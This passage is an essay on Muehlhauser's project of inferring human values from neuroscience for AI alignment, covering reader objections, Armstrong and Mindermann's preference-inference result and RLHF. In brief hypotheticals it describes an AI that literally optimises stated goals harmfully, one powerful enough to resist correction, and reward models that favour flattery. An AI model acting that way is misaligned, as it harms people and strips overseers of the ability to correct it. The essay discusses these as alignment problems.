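The two claims are compatible if "absolute" means only that a value doesn't depend on the other options available. Muehlhauser gave Glimcher's argument for this kind of absolute value two weeks later. Suppose someone learns to choose $1,000,000 worth of goods over $100,000 worth, and separately learns to choose $1,000 worth over $100 worth. If her brain stored only how each option had compared with its alternative, she would take the $1,000 over the $100,000, because she had chosen the first and rejected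 the second. People don't usually do this, so some part of the brain must store more than the comparison. But a value can be independent of the alternatives and still depend on expectations. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin pointed out that a salary of $50,000 feels like a loss to someone who expected $60,000. In their model, shoppers will pay more for shoes if they had expected to buy them. If a shopper's expectations changed from day to day, measurements of how much she values the shoes would change too, and each would be accurate for her expectations that day.

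### What the neurons add

Muehlhauser presented the brain as a third source of evidence in *A Crash Course in the Neuroscience of Human Motivation*, a 20-page tutorial he posted on 19 August 2011. He thought that looking directly at the algorithms behind human wanting might help people discover what they want. He said he was summarizing mainstream science rather than arguing for its conclusions, which would take a couple of 500-page books. He relied mostly on Glimcher's book and on recordings from monkeys, many of them taken while the animals made choices by moving their eyes.

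Muehlhauser's boldest conclusion was that utilities are real numbers from 0 to 1,000, measured in spikes per second. Most economists treat utility as ordinal, meaning it gives only the order of a person's preferences. Muehlhauser thought firing rates made it cardinal, so that the sizes of the differences are meaningful too. If a person's neurons fired 40 times a second for tea, 60 for coffee and 100 for juice, the preference for juice over coffee would be twice as strong as the preference for coffee over tea. An AI could use such numbers to weigh a large benefit against several small drawbacks, which it couldn't do with only a ranking.

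One reader downvoted the tutorial for this sentence, objecting that an outcome with negative utility in the usual sense could still produce a high firing rate. Muehlhauser replied that he hadn't meant utility in that sense and added a qualification to the text. He meant only a quantity for predicting choices from the firing of certain neurons in the last stage of the brain's choice circuit.

The qualification makes the claim much less useful to an AI designer. A signal that predicts the next choice will predict a smoker's next cigarette as readily as anything he values on reflection. By Muehlhauser's account, these neurons also encode values that the brain has already rescaled to the available options, so adding a fourth drink would change the values encoded for tea, coffee and juice even if the person liked each as much as before.

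An AI would need the values as they are before that rescaling. Muehlhauser's list of the field's open questions begins with where the brain stores these values and how they reach the choice circuit. He called theories on the subject "far more speculative" than the rest of the tutorial and left them out. Hayden and Niv doubt that such values always exist. People struggle to put a precise value on an orange, perhaps because they can choose without calculating one. Someone choosing between an orange and a car, for example, can see at once which is better. If people do choose this way, some of the unreliable reports in *Inferring Our Desires* come from people who had no settled desire to report, and a brain scan would not find one either.

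Another reader noted that most of the studies used monkeys and that the tutorial covered little that is specific to human values, such as the influence of culture and deliberation. He suggested calling the subject the neuroscience of primate values.

### The 2012 paper

In a comment on a neuroscience book that describes three competing systems of motivation, Muehlhauser imagined that people would use this kind of information to extrapolate human preferences, or that an AI would do so for them. He developed the idea with Louie Helm, a colleague at the institute, and the result is the fullest statement of his case.

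Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, start with moral philosophy, imagining a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles it receives, literally and forever, throughout the universe. No existing theory seems safe to give it. A genie told to minimize suffering could painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy human desires could rewire people's brains so that they only wanted to lie quietly on the ground. Fully understanding how the brain produces desire would make that rewiring easier, so it helps only if the AI also has the right goal.

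The paper then uses psychology and neuroscience to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. It repeats the evidence on self-reports and adds that the smell of fresh bread, a foul odor too faint to notice or a feeling of cleanliness can sway moral judgments. Later research has weakened this evidence too. When Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled experiments on disgust and moral judgment in 2015, they found a small average effect that disappeared once they corrected for unpublished null results.

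The neuroscience in the paper is more secure. The brain values actions by habit and by deliberation, computes the value of an option from several attributes, and adjusts that value according to what a person is looking at or already owns. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that the brain encodes human values in a complex, changing form that is hard to specify. These findings show that the process of valuing is complex, but a complex process can serve a simple goal. A chess program, for example, may use an elaborate formula to evaluate positions though it is built only to win. The genie examples are better evidence that the goals themselves are complex, because people reject each simple goal once they see what it would lead to.

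Muehlhauser and Helm respond to this complexity by recommending ideal preference theories, which define what is good for people as what they would want under better conditions, such as having full information. They count Yudkowsky's CEV as one of these theories. People already have desires about their desires. In the paper's example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Extrapolation might remove such conflicts, leaving values that are simpler and easier to give to an AI. It might also bring different people's values closer together. If one person wants to worship Jesus and another Allah, and both learned that neither exists, their desires might converge somewhat. Muehlhauser and Helm offer this as a hope, and ask how far values would converge, whose values to extrapolate and whether anyone could run the process without doing unacceptable harm. They also assume that preferences are the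 right description of human values, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

Muehlhauser and Helm's most specific proposal concerns inconsistent choices. In 2004, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen published algorithms that learn a person's utility function by treating inconsistent choices as random departures from it. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that many of these departures are not random. The brain's goal-directed system may contain something like a consistent utility function, which habits and other simpler systems often override. Researchers could try to predict when this happens and discount those choices. Muehlhauser had suggested the same idea in January 2012 in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, where he hoped that CEV could use the result.

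Muehlhauser's taste for salty food shows how the two methods differ. Suppose he eats chips on seven evenings out of ten. An algorithm that assumes his lapses are random would conclude that he probably prefers to eat the chips, because he does so more often than not. Now suppose brain data show that he ate them out of habit on six of those seven evenings. On the other four evenings, he ate chips once and refused them three times, which suggests that he prefers not to eat them. In *A brief tutorial on preferences in AI*, Muehlhauser wrote that he knew of nobody in AI who had tried an algorithm of this kind. When readers doubted that it would contribute to CEV, he replied that he didn't know what CEV would require and was "hacking away at the edges".

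In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm also use neuroscience to answer a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a few modest conditions. They reply that the theorem is a severe problem only for ordinal preferences, and that the brain encodes preferences cardinally. However, Amartya Sen had shown by 1970 that the impossibility remains with cardinal utilities unless they can be compared between people, and firing rates do not make that comparison possible. If one person's neurons fire 100 times a second for an option and another's fire 50 times, it doesn't follow that the first person cares twice as much.

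### The unfinished sequence

Muehlhauser meant all of this to contribute to the metaethics series he had announced in April 2011. By the time of the *Crash Course*, he had written 21 preparatory posts but only four in the series itself. He ended the fourth by promising "empathic metaethics", which would help people who ask moral questions by working out the mental processes that produce those questions. He admitted that he didn't know the details, partly because cognitive neuroscience was incomplete.

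When some readers thought Muehlhauser had secretly solved metaethics, he denied it and explained his plan. He would first survey research on how human values work, how to extract preferences from what brains do, and how to extrapolate those preferences. Then he would list the open problems and invite others to work on them together, as mathematicians had done in the Polymath projects.

In *No-Nonsense Metaethics* (2017), the page that collects his metaethics posts, Muehlhauser called the series unfinished and said he had never got around to writing the posts on empathic metaethics. By then he worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, and had summarized some initial thoughts on the subject in one section of a report for it. He adapted that section into *Quick thoughts on empathic metaethics* and made it the concluding post of the series, six years after the previous one.

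## Objections and the points on which the two sides part

The LessWrong readers who objected to Muehlhauser's plan in 2011 doubted that the science he reported was about values. Few of them disputed the science itself, and most shared his aim of giving an AI good goals.

### Drives and values

*The Neuroscience of Desire* opens with the claim that achieving goals means satisfying desires. One of the readers who rejected this claim gave the example of a man who is selfish only because he wants to do the right thing and mistakenly believes that selfishness is right. An AI that satisfied his selfish desires would not achieve his goal.

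A reader called steven0461 argued this point with a hypothetical case in the comments on *Inferring Our Desires*. He imagined learning that many of his seemingly random actions were subtly aimed at invading Moldova, because aliens had put something like mind-control lasers in his brain. In this case he can't detect the drive by introspection, and a future in which somebody invades Moldova seems no better to him than any other. He thought that in an important sense he would not care about invading Moldova. Yet a brain scan or a careful observer of his behavior might detect the drive. It would be missing only from his own account of what he wants, and Muehlhauser trusted self-report less than the other sources of evidence.

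Addiction is a real case of something similar. In *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) write that an addict's desire for a drug "takes on a life of its own". They add that people have little direct control over their dopamine systems, but that this doesn't mean they have no control over how those systems affect their actions. An AI that measured only the strength of the craving would miss whatever in the person resists it.

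Muehlhauser never proposed that an AI should obey such drives. CEV would be based on what steven0461 would want if he knew about the lasers, and one reader suspected that he would want the aliens to turn them off. Another replied that "once you're corrupted, you're corrupted", since someone controlled by aliens reveals little about human motivation. This is a real difficulty because extrapolation has to start from the person as he is, so somebody must decide which parts of him do the reflecting and which parts he reflects on.

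A case in *Wanting to Want*, a LessWrong discussion of desires about desires, shows why that decision is hard. Larry, who was brought up to believe that homosexuality is wrong, is attracted to his neighbor Ted. He finds the attraction repulsive and desperately wants to be rid of it, so he disowns a desire, as the addict does. One reader suggested that Larry really wants to do the right thing, and wants to stop being gay only because he is mistaken about what the right thing is. On this reading, the conflict would disappear if he knew better. An AI that removed every disowned desire would harm Larry. Correcting his belief first would help him, but the AI would have to count the belief as a mistake, and no measurement of his reward system could show that it was one.

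Someone else asked steven0461 what he would do if the considerations that move him turned out to be a semi-random collection with no coherent ethics behind them. He granted that this might be partly true, but said it didn't make him want to follow a brain scan instead of what seemed right to him. This is a good reason not to let a scan overrule a person's considered judgment, but a weaker reason to ignore scans altogether. In Yudkowsky's example, looking into Fred's mind reveals the hatred behind his talk of protecting others, and Fred himself would want to know that.

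The science may also measure something other than desire. The philosophers Lauria and Deonna contrast the view that a desire is a state that motivates action with the view that it is a positive evaluation of something. One of the dogmas they ask readers to scrutinize is that the reward system is the key to understanding desire. If desires are evaluations, a detailed account of what drives action could still leave them out.

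Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, asks whether subjective value is just the scientific name for desire. Neuroeconomists define subjective value as the average firing rate of particular groups of neurons that predict choices. These rates are proportional to expected utility when someone's choices fit expected utility theory, and they still track the choices when those violate the theory, as in the Allais paradox.

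Hartner tries several ways of matching this quantity with desire in the ordinary sense, and each one fails. If desire is subjective value, people desire every option to some degree, including those they turn down, so saying that a choice required a desire explains almost nothing. If desire is utility, it ought to predict choice, but the Allais paradox shows that it doesn't always. Hartner concludes that neuroeconomists took their concepts from economics and the field "does not even aim to explain our ordinary concept of desire".

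His argument about rejected options seems hasty, since a person can desire both tea and coffee and choose coffee because the desire for it is stronger. The definition itself is a bigger problem for value extraction, because a quantity that follows people's choices even when they are inconsistent cannot show which choices were mistakes. Behavior has the same defect, which is partly why Muehlhauser wanted to look inside the brain.

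The two sides therefore agree that an AI should not adopt raw drives, but they disagree about what it needs to know instead. In steven0461's view, it should start with what seems right to a person on reflection. Muehlhauser argues that the processes that produce those judgments are also in the brain, so an AI that could read them would predict the results of reflection better than the person could. But his argument needs a neuroscience of moral reflection, and the studies he had summarized were mostly about choosing between rewards.

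### What the brain can tell us about right and wrong

Koi, in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, summarizes the view of the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder that to be moral is to act on what one intrinsically desires, provided that one desires the right thing. Even if neuroscience could identify the desire, this desire-centered theory would still need a separate account of what is right.

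Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on LessWrong, was skeptical, and in the comments on *Heading Toward* he got Muehlhauser to concede that the neuroscience was not crucial to metaethics. Nesov also worried that a mass of empirical facts would distract from the question of how to interpret them, and he predicted that the series would produce confusion, some debate and little new understanding.

Muehlhauser defended a narrower position that August, when a reader of *Do Humans Want Things?* complained that words such as "value" and "want" blurred the difference between what people do and what they should do. He answered that he was using the words only descriptively. He wanted to understand the system that causes human behavior before applying that knowledge to what humans or a Friendly AI should do. The reader accepted the clarification but remained "deeply skeptical" that a descriptive understanding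 could help with Friendly AI.

The disagreement is partly about what moral words mean. Muehlhauser attributed to Nesov and to Wei Dai, another regular commenter, the view that people share a single concept of "ought" or "right". On such a view, "right" may mean the same thing in "the right way to treat people" as in "the right way to handle uncertainty". Nobody would decide how to handle uncertainty by measuring what people find rewarding, so perhaps nobody should decide how to treat people that way either. Muehlhauser doubted that people share such a concept, and said he had reasons from psychology and neuroscience that he planned to write up. If he was right, brain research would still bear on metaethics, but through the study of concepts rather than reward.

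One commenter defended a scientific approach by comparing morality with heredity. Gregor Mendel wrote of hereditary "factors" without knowing what they were. Later scientists identified them with stretches of DNA because that explained his laws, without needing to ask what he had meant by the word. Brain researchers might find out what moral words refer to in the same way. But biologists agreed on the patterns of inheritance that any candidate had to explain. People disagree about which acts are right, so there is no comparable set of results for testing a theory of morality.

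Kaj Sotala, who has argued for more psychology in AI safety, had a similar dispute some years later. He called defining human values a core problem that people could understand only with the help of psychology. A critic replied that the question belongs to philosophy, because what people believe doesn't show what is good. The critic added that an AI should do what is right even if a corrupt government or a racist electorate wants something else. Sotala answered that philosophers had tried for 2,500 years to write down principles that give clear answers in every situation. He thought they could not succeed, since nobody has defined even a concept as simple as "man" without counterexamples.

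If Sotala is right, an AI has to learn values from people instead of receiving them as a short list of rules, but it doesn't necessarily have to learn them from brains. People's arguments, laws and stories also contain much information about values that nobody can reduce to a definition.

Such sources also record the culture and deliberation that one reader found missing from Muehlhauser's neuroscience of "primate values". Muehlhauser accepted the complaint and replied that scientists knew a fair amount about specifically human values, but that he hadn't written much about it yet. Studying a monkey's choice between juices may show how brains compare rewards, but not how a person comes to oppose slavery or keep a promise to someone who has died.

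### Checking the answer

One reader of *Inferring Our Desires* questioned how researchers could check a description of someone's values drawn from her brain. The reader imagined testing the method by building a small community to suit its residents' brain scans. A questionnaire can't show whether the community is a success if people's words are unreliable, and their choice to stay proves little if their actions are unreliable too. More scans would only repeat the method under test. The best measure the reader could suggest was the rates of depression and suicide, which the reader admitted was crude.

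Existing work on decoding preferences has the same dependence. Researchers at the University of Toronto have used infrared light shone through the skull to detect which of two drinks a person prefers. To score such a decoder, researchers must already know the preference, which they normally learn from what people say or do. The decoder can then be no more authoritative than that evidence. *Knowing the Mind from Brain Data*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, adds that errors can compound when researchers infer a mental state from brain activity and then a future state from that one. Extrapolation would add a third step. If each step were right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time.

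Another reader replied that what people do and say are still the two best sources, and that combining them across many people should work fairly well. This is sensible because sources that fail in different ways can correct one another. It also fits Muehlhauser's most specific proposal, to use brain data to interpret choices rather than replace them.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later showed that a deeper problem remains even if an observer knows exactly how a person would behave in every possible situation. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), they split an explanation of behavior into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which describes how she turns wants into actions. Her behavior, or policy, is written π:

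π = p(R)

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose Anna always takes coffee when someone offers her coffee or tea. At least three explanations fit:

| How Anna chooses | Value of coffee | Value of tea | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes what she values most | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Takes what she values least | 0 | 1 | Coffee |
| Takes coffee regardless of value | 0 | 0 | Coffee |

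Watching Anna for longer doesn't help, because the explanations always predict the same behavior. The same problem arises for any behavior, however complicated. If a planner and reward function fit the behavior, we can reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses the signs back before acting. The new pair fits the behavior equally well, but it implies that the person hates everything she loved according to the original pair.

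Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Given a complete description of what Anna does, it takes only a short addition to say that she has no preferences, or that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. A realistic account would have to separate her goals from her biases. It would contain more information than the behavior alone and would probably be longer, so a preference for simplicity would tend to select against it.

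Brain data might distinguish between sets of desires that produce the same behavior. One LessWrong commenter imagined a person with two desires, X and Y, and a filter that blocks every action aimed at Y. She behaves exactly like someone who wants only X, so observing her behavior would never reveal Y. But her brain would be different, and an AI that could read it might discover the second desire. People do suppress desires that they are afraid to act on or even mention, so brain data has a real advantage over behavior alone.

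But the description already contains an interpretation. The same filter counts as fear if Y is a longing and as self-control if Y is a temptation, and the wiring could be identical in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann hold that an observer needs *normative assumptions* to tell them apart. These are assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them.

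Muehlhauser's proposal to discount choices made from habit relies on one of these assumptions, that a person's goal-directed system reflects her values and her habits do not. Researchers can test whether a choice was habitual, for example by making the outcome worse and seeing whether the person keeps choosing it, but they can't test the assumption itself. Most people would accept it for a habit of eating chips. They might reject it for a habit of kindness that a person would abandon if she stopped to calculate. Neuroscience can supply some of the facts that behavior leaves out, but researchers can't use it to decide which of those facts should count.

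### Whether the science would arrive in time

One commenter objected in 2011 that machine intelligence would probably come before the technology to scan and understand brains in enough detail. Intelligent machines might then work out how the brain functions, but it would be too late to use brain scans to tell the first ones what people want.

Others were more hopeful. A reader of Muehlhauser's *Crash Course* said such research made it seem considerably more plausible that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain this century. Another LessWrong reader suggested making the AI a good scientist and letting it design the scanner and run the experiments, while people spot-checked its work. That would shorten the wait, but people would have to trust the AI with the research before it had learned their values.

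So far the commenter who expected machines first has been right. Developers now shape the values of highly capable AI models without reading anyone's brain. The models learn a great deal about human values from text, and further training makes them act on some of those values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. A common formula for the probability that they prefer answer A to answer B is:

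P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the AI to produce answers that score highly.

Like Nielsen and Jensen's algorithms, this formula treats inconsistent choices as random departures from an underlying preference, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too. If people choose a flattering answer over a more accurate one 73% of the time, the reward model will score the flattering answer one point higher, whether people value flattery or are merely fooled by it.

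Developers can replace some of the human judgments with an AI's judgments, guided by written principles. Anthropic published a new version of its principles in January 2026, in *Claude's new constitution*, and uses the document in training. In it, Anthropic mostly explains why its Claude models should act in certain ways instead of listing rules. It also asks the models to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight for now, because the models' values may be flawed. This is a different way of supplying normative assumptions. Anthropic states them openly, so others can dispute them, but they are still Anthropic's own assumptions.

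The two sides also disagree about whether such approximations are good enough. One of Muehlhauser's critics argued in 2012 that only a precise understanding of human preference would be enough, and compared anything less to a wish to a genie. People judge a wish by the outcomes they can imagine, while a superintelligent AI would search all the outcomes it could bring about. It might choose one that fits the wording slightly better than the rest and that nobody had thought to rule out. A reader replied that an imperfect description would still be useful if somebody had to launch an AI early, and that such a description could rank unimagined futures low.

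The critic's argument is strongest if the AI gets its goal once and nobody can change it afterwards. A commenter on *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*, a later LessWrong post, contrasted such one-shot proposals with human feedback, which keeps people constantly involved. As long as developers can notice and correct errors, a rough account of human values can be useful. If an AI became powerful enough to resist correction, the account would again need to be precise, and current training methods don't achieve that precision.

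The same commenter had argued around 2010 that CEV was largely a matter of applied neuroscience. The commenter had predicted that researchers would have a tentative, brain-based draft of an AI's values before human-level AI was close, and now called this "a path not taken". When Sotala urged AI safety researchers to study more psychology, the careers organization 80,000 Hours replied that machine learning would be more useful for most of them.

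Some people have continued in Muehlhauser's direction. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Sotala proposed that values are mental representations that the brain has associated with positive or negative feeling, in ways that depend on context. June Ku has worked on a method for deriving one idealized utility function from the conflicting imperatives in an actual brain, which is close to what Muehlhauser had hoped CEV would do. Ku's method would need a far more complete model of the brain than anyone has.

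Other researchers use neuroscience to design the AI rather than to read people's values. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, by Steven Byrnes, is an example. A person's brain attaches good or bad associations to ideas such as justice, friendship and eating. If an intervention made the idea of the moon attractive enough to someone, that person's plans and even philosophy would come to revolve around the moon. Byrnes suggests doing the same with the idea of human flourishing in an AI that learns as the brain does. The AI would rely on whatever concept of flourishing it had learned, so the plan could work without scanning anyone's brain for values, provided that concept is a good one.

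Patrick Mineault and colleagues surveyed the wider field in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). Their suggestions include training AI systems on brain data and inferring the brain's loss functions, the quantities its learning processes reduce. Success would reveal what shapes human motivation, but people may disown what shaped them, as steven0461 disowned the lasers.

More recent experiments have modest aims. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), Julia Santaniello and colleagues recorded activity in people's prefrontal cortex while they watched or guided an AI agent, and found that the signals were related to how well the agent performed. An AI could use such signals as feedback without asking people for a rating. The researchers could check their results because each task had its own measure of success, but no such measure exists for human values as a whole.
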